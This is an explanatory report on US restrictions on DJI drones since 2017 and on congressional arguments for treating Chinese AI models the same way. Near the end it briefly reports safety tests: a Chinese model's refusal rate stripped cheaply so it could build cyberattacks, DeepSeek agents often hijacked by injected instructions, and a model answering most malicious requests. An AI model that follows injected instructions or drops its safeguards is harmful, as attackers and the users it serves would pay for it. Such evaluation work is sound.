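# US restrictions on DJI drones as a precedent for limiting Chinese AI products

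## How DJI came to dominate civilian drones, and the security case against it

DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the world's civilian drones. The United States has restricted its products step by step since 2017. Some members of Congress now cite these restrictions to argue for limits on Chinese artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether US policy toward a drone maker can guide policy toward Chinese AI.

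In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees cited DJI, along with the telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, as a reason to act early against Chinese AI models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 and that reports annually, has also used the comparison. Much of the debate concerns open-weight AI models, whose learned parameters anyone can download to run the model on their own computer. How well the comparison holds depends partly on how DJI won its market and partly on how strong the evidence against the company is.

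### How DJI won its market

Frank Wang founded DJI in 2006 while he was a student in Hong Kong. He wanted to make a flying toy that would not crash half the time, according to the South China Morning Post's *The story of drone pioneer DJI*. The company's first products were parts for other people's aircraft, mainly flight controllers, the electronics that keep an aircraft steady in flight. By 2009 its controllers were good enough to fly an unmanned helicopter around Mount Everest. Flying a drone in those years still meant soldering components and spending hours on forums to get them working, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's March 2020 article *DJI Won the Drone Wars, and Now It's Paying the Price*.

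DJI's Phantom, released in 2013 at $629, came ready to fly. "You just put on the props and go," the drone consultant Colin Snow said in *China's DJI holds a commanding lead in the red-hot consumer drone market*, an article from the Chinese business school CKGSB. Buyers still had to supply a camera, usually a GoPro. DJI and GoPro planned to build a drone together but fell out over the profits, so DJI started making its own cameras. The Phantom 3, released in 2015, had a built-in camera that swivelled and sent live video to the operator's screen.

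By then DJI also ran factories in Shenzhen that could make most of a drone's key parts. The company boasted that it could design a part in the morning and test it that afternoon, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DJI continues to stay ahead of its rivals*. American competitors could not keep up. 3D Robotics, a California startup that raised $170 million, released its Solo drone in mid-2015 without a gimbal, the mount that holds a camera still in flight, because it could not make the part on time. When the gimbal arrived, a Solo with camera and gimbal cost $1,700, against about $1,300 for the equivalent Phantom. 3D Robotics turned to software, some of it for DJI's drones. GoPro's drone, the Karma, lost power in mid-air within weeks of its 2016 launch, and GoPro left the business in 2018. Prices fell far, and one former DJI employee told Bloomberg Businessweek that Wang had "created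 a race to the bottom".

The South China Morning Post attributed DJI's price advantage largely to its location in China. But Yuneec, another Chinese maker, had the same production advantages, and in 2018 all of DJI's rivals combined held less than a third of the market. State money helped at some point. DJI made hundreds of successful subsidy applications in 2020, according to an article the judge quoted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (D.D.C. 2025). But DJI had already beaten its American competitors by then, so those subsidies cannot explain its victory.

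Estimates of DJI's market share differ mostly because they measure different markets:

- **World, consumer drones:** 70% around 2015, by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan's estimate, and over 90% by June 2024.
- **World, the whole drone sector:** nearly 70% in February 2025. The figure comes from testimony to the USCC that Judge Garcia quoted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).
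- **United States, all drone sales:** about 77% in March 2020, by the research firm Drone Industry Insights' estimate. No rival had more than 4%.
- **United States, commercial, local-government and hobbyist drones:** 70 to 90% in December 2025, a Wall Street Journal range that appears in Scientific American's *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Drones, Citing National Security Risks*.
- **United States, public-safety agencies:** about 90% of the drones that state and local agencies held in 2020, by a Bard College count. This is a share of fleets, not of sales.

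Police purchasing rules may have strengthened DJI's lead. Spencer Gore, who ran a small American drone maker, complained in 2020 that tenders often listed specifications only DJI could meet. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he gave a specific example, a Kansas Highway Patrol tender whose numbers exactly matched those of a DJI model.

### Data reaching China

A drone over a dam or a crime scene records video and location, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence could obtain both. The Los Angeles office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement wrote in a bulletin that it had "moderate confidence" that DJI was giving the Chinese government data on critical infrastructure and law enforcement. DJI said the bulletin was based on "false and misleading claims".

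The legal argument against DJI is stronger than the bulletin. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". In *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Harrell (2025) writes that this appears to let the government compel companies to help. If that reading is right, users can rely on DJI's assurances about their data only to the extent that DJI can refuse a government order.

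Harrell checked a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none that clearly involved a big international Chinese technology company helping with the hacking. He cautions against taking too much comfort from this, because the details of some hacks remain secret and Beijing may be holding back until Chinese products are too deeply embedded to remove. The second reason is plausible but very hard to test, since years of good behaviour would be consistent with Beijing either waiting or having no such plan.

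Outside firms have examined DJI's software several times. Kivu Consulting, which DJI hired in 2018, found that the one app with an internet connection uploaded data only with the user's consent, and only to American servers except for crash reports, which went to China. In 2020 Booz Allen Hamilton found no unauthorised transfers to China, with the same exception for crash data. In July of that year the security firms Synacktiv and GRIMM reported that DJI's Android app could collect a phone's identifying numbers, though they found no evidence that any had gone to China. In 2024 FTI Consulting concluded that all transmissions to DJI's own infrastructure stayed in the United States. DJI also offers a "local data mode", which stops the flight app from exchanging data with the internet.

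The unclassified part of a Pentagon analysis from May 2021 found "no malicious code or intent" in two drones from DJI's "Government Edition" line and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon disowned that conclusion in July 2021 and said it still regarded DJI's systems as a potential threat.

The public record does show that DJI has been careless with security. In 2017 it accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub a certificate that secured its web traffic. In early 2026 an engineer trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller gained access to about 7,000 of the company's vacuums. Such weak security can expose data to Chinese spies, or anyone else, without DJI's cooperation.

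### Hostile software updates

The stronger technical worry is that the manufacturer can change a drone's software after it has been audited. In December 2025, US security agencies issued a National Security Determination on foreign-made drones, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used as the basis for its bar on approving new foreign models. The agencies warned that such drones could be "disabled at will via software updates" (quoted in FCC, 2025).

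DJI has had the means to change its apps without going through Apple or Google. In 2017 The Register, a technology news site, reported that DJI's iPhone app contained a tool for changing its code without Apple's review, and Synacktiv and GRIMM showed in 2020 that the Android version could bypass Google's app store. Neither firm found a backdoor. DJI called the findings "typical software concerns" and said it forced updates for safety, to stop users from removing altitude limits and geofencing, the software that keeps drones out of restricted airspace.

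DJI's use of geofencing shows how much control updates give the company over its drones. After the Islamic State group used DJI drones as bombs in Iraq in 2016, the company created a no-fly zone over nearly all of Iraq and Syria. In January 2025 it released an update that let its drones fly over previously restricted places, including military bases and power plants. Neither change was an attack, but both let DJI control from Shenzhen where drones in other countries could fly.

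Chinese law adds to the security concern. Since 2021, companies have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them, almost certainly before they can fix them, as Harrell points out. Government hackers could exploit the flaws in the meantime. Keeping a drone offline protects it from harmful updates but also prevents it from receiving fixes.

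The evidence for this claim is therefore about what the drones could do. The determination cites general US guidance on foreign drones. CBS News' *FCC banning new foreign-made drones, a move China calls "discriminatory"* reports DJI's complaint that the government had released none of the information behind its decision.

### Dependence on a rival's supply

The supply argument applies even if DJI's drones are never used for spying. If nearly every police department, surveyor and crop sprayer flies one company's drones, China could hurt all of them by stopping exports of aircraft, batteries or parts. The determination, as quoted by the FCC, states that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States", and according to the law firm Pillsbury, it lists "supply chain vulnerabilities" among the threats.

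DJI's market share is the main evidence of American dependence on Chinese drones, and nobody seriously disputes it. Michael Robbins, head of the drone industry group AUVSI, also cited a precedent in related goods, Beijing's willingness to restrict rare-earth magnets. AUVSI has paid for lobbying in favour of a ban on DJI, as have the American drone makers Skydio and BRINC. Gene Robinson, a Texan without that interest who uses nine DJI drones for police training and forensic work, described the same dependence. He told CBS News that the restrictions would hurt, but that the country was "paying the price" for sending the manufacturing to China.

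DJI usually replies that concerns about its data security "reflect protectionism". Whether or not that is true, the US would still depend on a single supplier under a rival government's jurisdiction, even if DJI were perfectly honest. The better objection is that the restrictions are too broad, because dependence on China is no reason to stop buying from allies. Arthur Erickson, head of the Texas drone maker Hylio, welcomed DJI's departure but called it "crazy" to cover every foreign drone and component.

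### Links to China's military and to Xinjiang

Human-rights groups describe Xinjiang, in north-west China, as a police state that has confined as many as a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps. The best evidence of DJI's ties to the region's police came from the company itself. In 2017 DJI announced on its website a "strategic cooperation" deal to provide police drones to Xinjiang's public security bureau. The statement disappeared after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about it. In response, DJI did not deny the agreement but said that the person who knew about it had left.

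The same article reported, citing unnamed former employees, that DJI had built a system for tracking drones in Chinese airspace and supplied it to China's air force without DJI's name on it. Some said the work followed a near-collision between a DJI drone and a fighter jet in 2016; others disputed that. DJI's president, Roger Luo, said only that he knew nothing of the jet incident. Keeping drones away from aircraft is ordinary safety work, but the customer was the military, and the omission of DJI's name is awkward for a company that has long played down its military ties.

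The Pentagon goes much further and lists DJI as a "Chinese military company". DJI sued, and the case shows that some of the public evidence is weak. The Pentagon argued that DJI was state-owned because three state-controlled investors, China Chengtong, Guangdong Hengjian and SDIC, had invested in it, but could not say how much. A DJI executive swore that Chengtong had left by June 2023, that Guangdong Hengjian had never invested, and that SDIC had been a passive investor in a fund under an American manager. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia could not consider that statement because it came too late for the official record, but still found too little evidence of state ownership or control. DJI has said elsewhere that state-linked investors hold less than 6% of the company and less than 1% of the votes.

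Two more claims failed in September 2025. One was that DJI was affiliated with China's industry ministry, based mainly on its help in drafting a safety standard for civilian drones. The other was that DJI was in a "military-civil fusion" zone, where China encourages civilian firms to contribute to defence. The Pentagon's report implied that a DJI building was in such a zone in Xi'an, but the building is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away.

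The claim that survived concerns state assistance. In December 2020 a Chinese planning agency with links to the country's top military body recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and cash. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any help through this status. In an August 2026 opinion by Judge Garcia, the appeals court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. But 1,636 centres have the status, and DJI's lawyers pointed out that holders include makers of dishwashers and sausages. The status is weak evidence of military work, even if it satisfies the statute.

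The Pentagon's remaining reasons are largely secret. It classified one of its two grounds for finding that DJI received state assistance, and its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The appeals court sent the question of DJI's contribution back to the lower court, which may examine the classified material. Public evidence of military use comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies have fitted DJI drones with small explosives. This shows that the drones are useful in war, but not that DJI works for the Chinese military. DJI prohibits combat use and suspended sales to its business partners in Russia and Ukraine.

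After the 2025 ruling, DJI (2025) announced that the court had confirmed it "has no ties to the military". This overstates the ruling, which left the company on the list. In June 2026 the Pentagon published new reasons for the listing. It cited a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police (a Chinese paramilitary force) and a state award called "Single Champion", and repeated the claims about the industry ministry and a fusion zone. The appeals judges said it was unclear whether the new reasons had factual support.

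## What each US measure against DJI does, 2017 to 2026

Several parts of the US government have restricted DJI under different legal powers, but no single law bans the company. Most of the measures limit what federal agencies may buy or what Americans may sell to DJI. Only the FCC's listing of December 2025 keeps DJI drones out of the ordinary retail market, and it applies only to new models.

| Date | Measure | What it stops | What stays legal |
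|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army order | Army use of DJI products | Use by everyone else |
| December 2019 | Section 848, fiscal 2020 defence act | Pentagon purchase and use of Chinese drones | Civilian agencies' purchases |
| January 2020 | Interior Department order | Non-emergency flights by about 800 drones | Emergency flights |
| December 2020 | Entity List | Unlicensed exports of US goods and technology to DJI | Buying from DJI |
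| December 2021 | Treasury investment ban | Trading in DJI's public securities | Buying its products |
| October 2022 | 1260H listing | Pentagon contracts with DJI, from June 2026 | Private sales |
| December 2023 | American Security Drone Act | Federal purchases; from December 2025, federal use and funding | State and local purchases with their own money |
| December 2024 | Section 1709, fiscal 2025 defence act | Nothing at once; sets a one-year deadline | All sales |
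| December 2025 | FCC Covered List | Approval of new models | Sale and use of approved models |
| July 2026 | Two FCC proposals | Imports and sales of some approved models, if adopted | Use of drones already bought |

### Bans on government purchases and use

On August 2, 2017, the Army, citing cyber vulnerabilities, ordered its units to stop using DJI products, uninstall the company's apps and remove batteries and storage cards. The order was internal, so it needed no new law and bound nobody outside the Army. In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended the purchase and use of off-the-shelf commercial drones from all manufacturers, but allowed waivers.

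Later officials could have lifted either order, but in December 2019 Congress put a ban into law through section 848 of the fiscal 2020 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defence policy law. Section 848 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China or by companies based there. It also covers drones assembled elsewhere with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by moving only the final assembly. The Pentagon may still use Chinese drones for purposes such as testing its defences against them. Contractors could keep flying DJI drones on Pentagon jobs until October 2024, when an amendment from the fiscal 2023 NDAA extended the ban to them.

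Civilian agencies could still choose which drones to use. In January 2020 Interior Secretary David Bernhardt grounded his department's fleet of about 800 drones, all made in China or containing Chinese parts. The order exempted emergencies such as wildfires and search and rescue. Like the Army's order, it relied on a department head's authority over the department's own equipment and did not affect other agencies.

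Congress passed the American Security Drone Act as part of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. Michael Robbins of AUVSI said the act extended the Pentagon's purchase ban to all federal agencies, in a statement carried by Unmanned Airspace's *Potential US DJI, Autel drone ban put on hold*. The act stopped new purchases of Chinese drones when it became law on December 22, 2023. It gave agencies two years to stop flying them, with exceptions for some security, wildfire and accident-investigation work.

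After the same two years, the act stopped recipients of federal money from spending it on Chinese drones. This affects the many police and fire departments that buy equipment with federal grants. But the act expressly lets state and local emergency services buy and fly Chinese drones with their own money, and it does not restrict businesses or hobbyists.

### Export, investment and military listings

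The Commerce Department added DJI to the Entity List in December 2020. Suppliers now need a licence to send DJI goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and Commerce said it would presume against granting most of them. Commerce cited human rights, accusing DJI and three other Chinese companies as a group of enabling abuses in China through genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, or of aiding exports that help repressive governments.

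The Entity List restricts only exports to a company, so American shops could keep importing DJI drones and their customers could keep buying them. The listing could make it harder for DJI to obtain American chips and software, but DJI remained the market leader.

A year later the Treasury Department put DJI on a separate list that bars Americans from buying or selling a company's publicly traded securities, again over surveillance in Xinjiang. DJI is privately held, so this had little immediate effect beyond making it impractical for the company to list its shares in the US.

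The Pentagon added DJI to its list of "Chinese military companies" in October 2022, without advance notice. The list is known as the 1260H list, after a section of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Congress created it mainly to identify companies and attached most of the penalties later. The Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with listed companies since June 30, 2026. A broader ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). Listed companies also cannot contract with the Department of Homeland Security or receive certain Energy Department grants, contracts and loans.

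For DJI's drones, the Pentagon contracting ban mostly duplicates section 848. The listing probably does more damage by discouraging other customers. DJI told the courts that two major clients had stopped buying from it and that several states had barred their agencies from using its drones. None of this makes it illegal for a private buyer to buy from DJI.

### From the Countering CCP Drones Act to section 1709

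Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, tried to extend restrictions on DJI to the private market with the Countering CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Drones Act. The bill would have put DJI on the FCC's Covered List. Listed equipment cannot get the approval it needs to enter the US market.

The House included Stefanik's proposal in its version of the fiscal 2025 NDAA in June 2024, but the Senate Armed Services Committee left it out of its own version a month later, as TechSpot reported. In September the House passed the proposal again as a separate bill, which the Senate never voted on. The final NDAA, signed on December 23, 2024, contained a compromise instead.

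That compromise, section 1709, required a national security agency to decide within a year whether communications and video equipment from DJI and another Chinese drone maker, Autel Robotics, posed an unacceptable risk. The equipment would go on the Covered List if an agency found such a risk, and the FCC also had to list both companies if no agency reached a decision in time.

The section also covers software, as well as the companies' subsidiaries, affiliates and partners, and firms with which they share or license technology. This breadth makes it harder for DJI to avoid a listing by selling the same product under another name.

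The government was responsible for evaluating DJI's products, and DJI could not make an agency start. Some coverage made the year sound like a chance for DJI to clear itself, including Tom's Hardware's *DJI narrowly escapes U.S. drone ban, for now*, whose headline said the company had a year to demonstrate its products' safety.

Several months into the year, DJI said that no assessment had begun. Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, wrote to the five agencies that could do one: Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. PetaPixel's *DJI Urges US Government to Start the Mandated Security Audit* (2025) published part of the letter. Rep. Elise Stefanik and two House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, also asked the intelligence director's office to speed up the work, according to her office's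 *Stefanik, Moolenaar, Crawford Request National Security Review of Chinese Drone Manufacturers*.

On December 21, 2025, two days before the deadline, an interagency security body determined that the equipment named in section 1709 posed unacceptable risks. The FCC listed DJI because of that finding, so the default listing never took effect. PetaPixel's *The FCC Is Hearing Public Appeals to Its Decision* (2026) wrote that the agencies seemed to have let the deadline pass instead of doing the audit. That is formally incorrect, but the government has not shown publicly that anyone examined DJI's products to reach the finding.

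### How the Covered List works

Any device that emits radio signals needs an FCC approval, called an equipment authorization, before a company can import or sell it in the United States. A drone needs one because it exchanges commands and video with its operator by radio. This gives the FCC control over which drones can enter the US market, even though another agency regulates aircraft.

The FCC keeps the Covered List under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. It adds equipment only after Congress, a national security agency or another body named in the act has found that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. Rules the FCC adopted in November 2022 bar new authorizations for anything on the list but leave existing ones in place.

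On December 22, 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, including associated software, to its Covered List. Section 1709 had named two Chinese companies, but this listing also covered drones from allied countries. The FCC (2025) said in a fact sheet that the decision applied on a "going forward basis" and would not disrupt the use of drones it had already authorized. Shops could also keep selling approved models, but the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Adds All Foreign Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* that the listing restricts manufacturers' changes to those models.

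The same notice added the DJI and Autel equipment described in section 1709. This entry overlaps with the general drone entry for drones made in China, but it also covers other DJI products that need FCC approval, such as wireless cameras and microphones. It applies based on who makes a product, regardless of where it is made. Another foreign company could avoid the general drone entry by moving production to the United States, but DJI equipment made there would still be listed.

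The government soon narrowed the general entry:

- **Individual approvals:** The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can clear a particular drone or component. Applicants must give a plan for moving production to the United States.
- **Vetted and American-made drones:** In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of cleared products, and those that meet the federal "Buy American" standard. The latter requires US assembly and at least 65% American components by value.
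- **Toy drones:** The FCC exempted these in June 2026, using a definition supplied by the Pentagon.

The exemptions for Blue UAS and Buy American drones were due to expire on January 1, 2027. In July 2026 the FCC extended them by a year and removed the end date for individual approvals (Rupprecht Law, 2026).

DJI drones were still on sale almost a year after the listing. In the late November shopping guide *Beat the U.S. drone ban with these Black Friday deals*, McMullen (2026) recommended buying soon because the restrictions were affecting stock levels.

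### Proposals to stop sales of approved models

The listing left a large gap because DJI could keep selling everything the FCC had already authorized. In October 2025, the FCC had already created a procedure that could close this gap. It lets the agency ban further imports and sales of a listed product without revoking the product's authorization, so owners can keep using what they have bought. In July 2026, the FCC twice proposed using this procedure on drones.

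The proposal of July 17 targets nine companies, eight of them suspected of selling relabelled DJI hardware. The evidence in the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) is uneven. Some of it comes from Reddit threads and a Facebook video comparing controllers. The better evidence comes from the applications of three companies, Lyno Dynamics, Spatial Hover and Skyhigh Tech, which included documents that still carried the branding or name of a company listed in section 1709. All eight failed to answer the FCC's inquiries as directed.

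The ninth company, XAG, is a Chinese maker of agricultural drones. It asked for more time to answer two questions because Chinese export controls might forbid it to reply. The FCC responded that a foreign government's rules did not excuse a company from answering.

The FCC says the Skyrover X1, sold by one of the nine companies, appears to be a relabelled DJI Mini 4 Pro. The proposal would stop sales of the Skyrover but not of the Mini 4 Pro, because it spares DJI's own approved models. Treating the two drones differently makes sense as a measure against evasion but is hard to explain as protection against the hardware itself.

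Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed a ban that would apply directly to DJI. It would end imports and sales of approved foreign drones that the agency calls "military-grade". The definition includes crop sprayers, docking stations, drones weighing 55 pounds or more at take-off, drones built for synchronised light shows, and drones with thermal cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser.

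Many of these are ordinary commercial tools. Read literally, the definition would cover DJI's Air 3S, a hobbyist camera drone that uses a small lidar sensor to avoid obstacles. The FCC asked whether its list included equipment that was not military-grade, so a final version could be narrower.

The first proposal would also give sellers 30 days to stop, while the second would give them 180. Rupprecht Law counts the longer period from the proposal's publication on August 3, which gives a cut-off around January 30, 2027. If the period runs from the publication of a final decision, sellers will have longer. The FCC does not appear to have adopted either proposal by early December 2026.

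### Customs holds and the withdrawn Commerce proposal

DJI had trouble importing drones before the FCC acted. In October 2024 it said that US customs was holding some shipments under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods with any content from Xinjiang involve forced labour. DJI denied that its products involved forced labour. The holds applied to particular shipments rather than the whole brand, but they are a possible cause of later shortages, as is the FCC's listing.

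The Commerce Department was meanwhile considering a broader rule. Its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules let it block or limit transactions in technology linked to foreign adversaries, and in January 2025 it asked for comments on using them against drones from China and Russia. Digital Camera World's *The US is once again proposing a DJI drone ban* reported that the department saw a risk that the drones could send data about US infrastructure to other countries, and that someone could take control of them remotely to cause a collision or falsify inspection data.

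Commerce withdrew the proposal in January 2026, a few weeks after the FCC's listing. The two measures would have overlapped, but Commerce's ICTS powers cover the use of a technology as well as its sale, so it could have written rules for software, data services and drones already in service. It could also have limited those rules to foreign adversaries instead of covering every foreign manufacturer. Commerce kept these powers after the withdrawal and could propose a similar rule again.

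### DJI's lawsuits

DJI is fighting the 1260H listing and the FCC's restrictions separately. In February 2026, it sued over the ban on importing new models. It had also asked the FCC to reconsider, and the Pentagon opposed that request in a filing that cited classified information. The court does not appear to have ruled on the February suit by early December.

The older case, filed in October 2024, is further along. On August 14, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected three of DJI's arguments, including its claim that the evidence of state assistance was insufficient, and accepted a fourth.

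DJI also argued that the Pentagon had violated its right to due process by listing it without warning. On the theory it chose, DJI had to show that the listing had largely shut it out of its business. Judge Garcia rejected the claim because DJI was still, by its own account, the market leader. The ruling does not settle whether the Pentagon may always list companies without notice. DJI had dropped another possible argument, that the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts, and the court did not decide it.

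DJI's third failed argument was unequal treatment. It said that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan held the same Chinese technology-centre status and also made products with military uses, but were not on the list. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

The appeals court sided with DJI on the Pentagon's finding that the company contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's explanation for that finding is classified, and the lower court had upheld the finding by piecing together reasons from elsewhere in the public record. Courts may judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave, so the lower court must reconsider the finding. It can also decide how much of the classified explanation, if any, DJI or its lawyers can see.

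DJI stays on the Pentagon's list in the meantime, and the case does not appear to have produced a later ruling. Winning the suit might not remove DJI from the list, because the suit concerns the January 2025 listing and the Pentagon listed the company again in June 2026 for additional reasons. Removal would not reopen the market to new DJI drones either. The August ruling left the FCC's restrictions in place, and these are separate from the Pentagon's list, as McNabb (2026) points out in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*.

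## How Congress and the USCC apply the comparison to Chinese AI

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their foreword describes a pattern they say the country has seen before. A foreign product spreads because it works well enough and American companies cannot match its price. By the time officials in Washington understand that the maker answers to the Chinese Communist Party, removing the product will take years and cost billions. The chairmen believe Chinese AI models are following the same path and want the government to act before the country comes to depend on them.

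Their examples are Huawei, ZTE and DJI. "In each case, the warning came early," they write. "The response came far too late." They expect AI to be harder to remove than hardware, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### What the inquiry found

The committees began the inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and extended it to the delivery company DoorDash in July. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the chairmen said Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

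Airbnb and DoorDash described more ordinary uses of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, one of the main worries about DJI.

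The case of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, better supports the chairmen's argument. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers could not easily have known that they were using Chinese technology. Relabelled drones present a similar problem, but the FCC could look for DJI's branding in the sellers' paperwork.

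The evidence that Chinese models are hard to replace is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in playing down its dependence, but even the six-month replacement would be much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers.

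Depending on a downloaded model also differs from depending on a drone. DJI could stop supplying aircraft and parts, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer changes its terms. The chairmen have a better argument about later versions. They report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

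### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading website for sharing open models, according to the committees' figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This figure doesn't measure American use, since a developer may never deploy a downloaded model and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

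Another common figure is that 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper (Luong 2026), attributes this rough estimate to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When the partner, Martin Casado, first gave the estimate to The Economist in 2025, it covered only startups that used open models. It is an investor's impression rather than a survey result, and it is weak evidence about large companies.

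The reasons for adopting the models are clearer. Luong notes that in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite test of ability at about a quarter of the price. In a later ranking that the committees reviewed, the highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. These results support the first step in the chairmen's argument, that the product is cheap and good enough to spread.

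### The security findings

Some of the report's findings have no close equivalent in the DJI case. One concerns distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The chairmen say the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs. This complaint is about how the companies made their models, so it would apply even if the models were safe to use.

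The report also cites tests in which the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Testers cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen point to breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. These risks are serious, but American companies' use of Chinese models does not cause them, because an attacker can download the same model whether or not Airbnb uses it.

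The public evidence about how Chinese AI models behave is better than the evidence about DJI's drones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The article describes the models as having consistently weak safeguards and strong alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views.

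One government evaluation tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American comparison models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. In a separate test of attempts to get around safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results apply to particular versions and are evidence of poor security rather than a deliberate backdoor. But the government published these tests, and it has published none for its December 2025 finding against DJI.

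### What the chairmen recommend

The report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also include regular testing of Chinese models, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also lists a programme to build American open-weight models.

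These main recommendations are milder than the comparison with DJI suggests. The FCC's listing keeps new foreign drones from private buyers as well as public agencies. Under the chairmen's proposed bans, Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support, as long as the work did not involve federal contracts or critical infrastructure.

### What Huawei, DJI and TikTok each add

The evidence on the cost of removing Chinese products comes from the case of Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a programme to "rip and replace" the equipment, initially with $1.9 billion. It raised the total to about $5 billion in December 2024, in the same defence act that set DJI's one-year deadline.

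DJI provides no such evidence, because the US government has not ordered private owners to remove their drones or paid to replace them nationwide. It is an example of dependence, with the foreword listing police departments, farmers, construction companies, surveyors, and power grid and pipeline operators among the users of DJI's drones. An early restriction might have left them with more suppliers, but it would also have denied them the best cheap drone on the market.

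The claim that Washington responded to DJI "far too late" is only partly right. The Army ordered its units to stop using DJI products in August 2017, more than eight years before the FCC acted, and Congress banned Pentagon purchases of Chinese drones in 2019. The foreword's account of DJI omits these steps and goes straight to December 2025. In the meantime, Washington left the private market almost untouched, along with state and local agencies spending their own money. Civilian federal agencies were slow too. The Interior Department flew its Chinese drones routinely until the end of October 2019, when it grounded them except for emergencies, and it formalised the grounding in a January 2020 order.

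It is also unclear how early the US would have had to restrict DJI to protect its American rivals. By about 2015, two years before the Army's order, DJI already dominated the consumer market and those rivals were struggling. A restriction early enough to help them would have come before much of the public evidence that DJI was a security risk. The DJI case therefore supports acting early only if the government is willing to act on much weaker evidence.

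TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance, is a precedent for a different remedy, forced divestiture. The foreword's passage on precedents does not mention TikTok. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the sensitive data TikTok collected from its users, but stressed that its ruling was narrow. A year later, TikTok's US business moved to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

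The TikTok case shows that courts may accept restrictions on a product that private citizens want to keep using. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, applies the comparison to Chinese AI apps that send user data to servers in China. It adds that most users of China's open-weight models run them on computers they control. The data argument that persuaded the Supreme Court in the TikTok case is therefore much weaker for Airbnb's use of Qwen, an open-weight model, than for DeepSeek's own app.

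### The USCC's case is different

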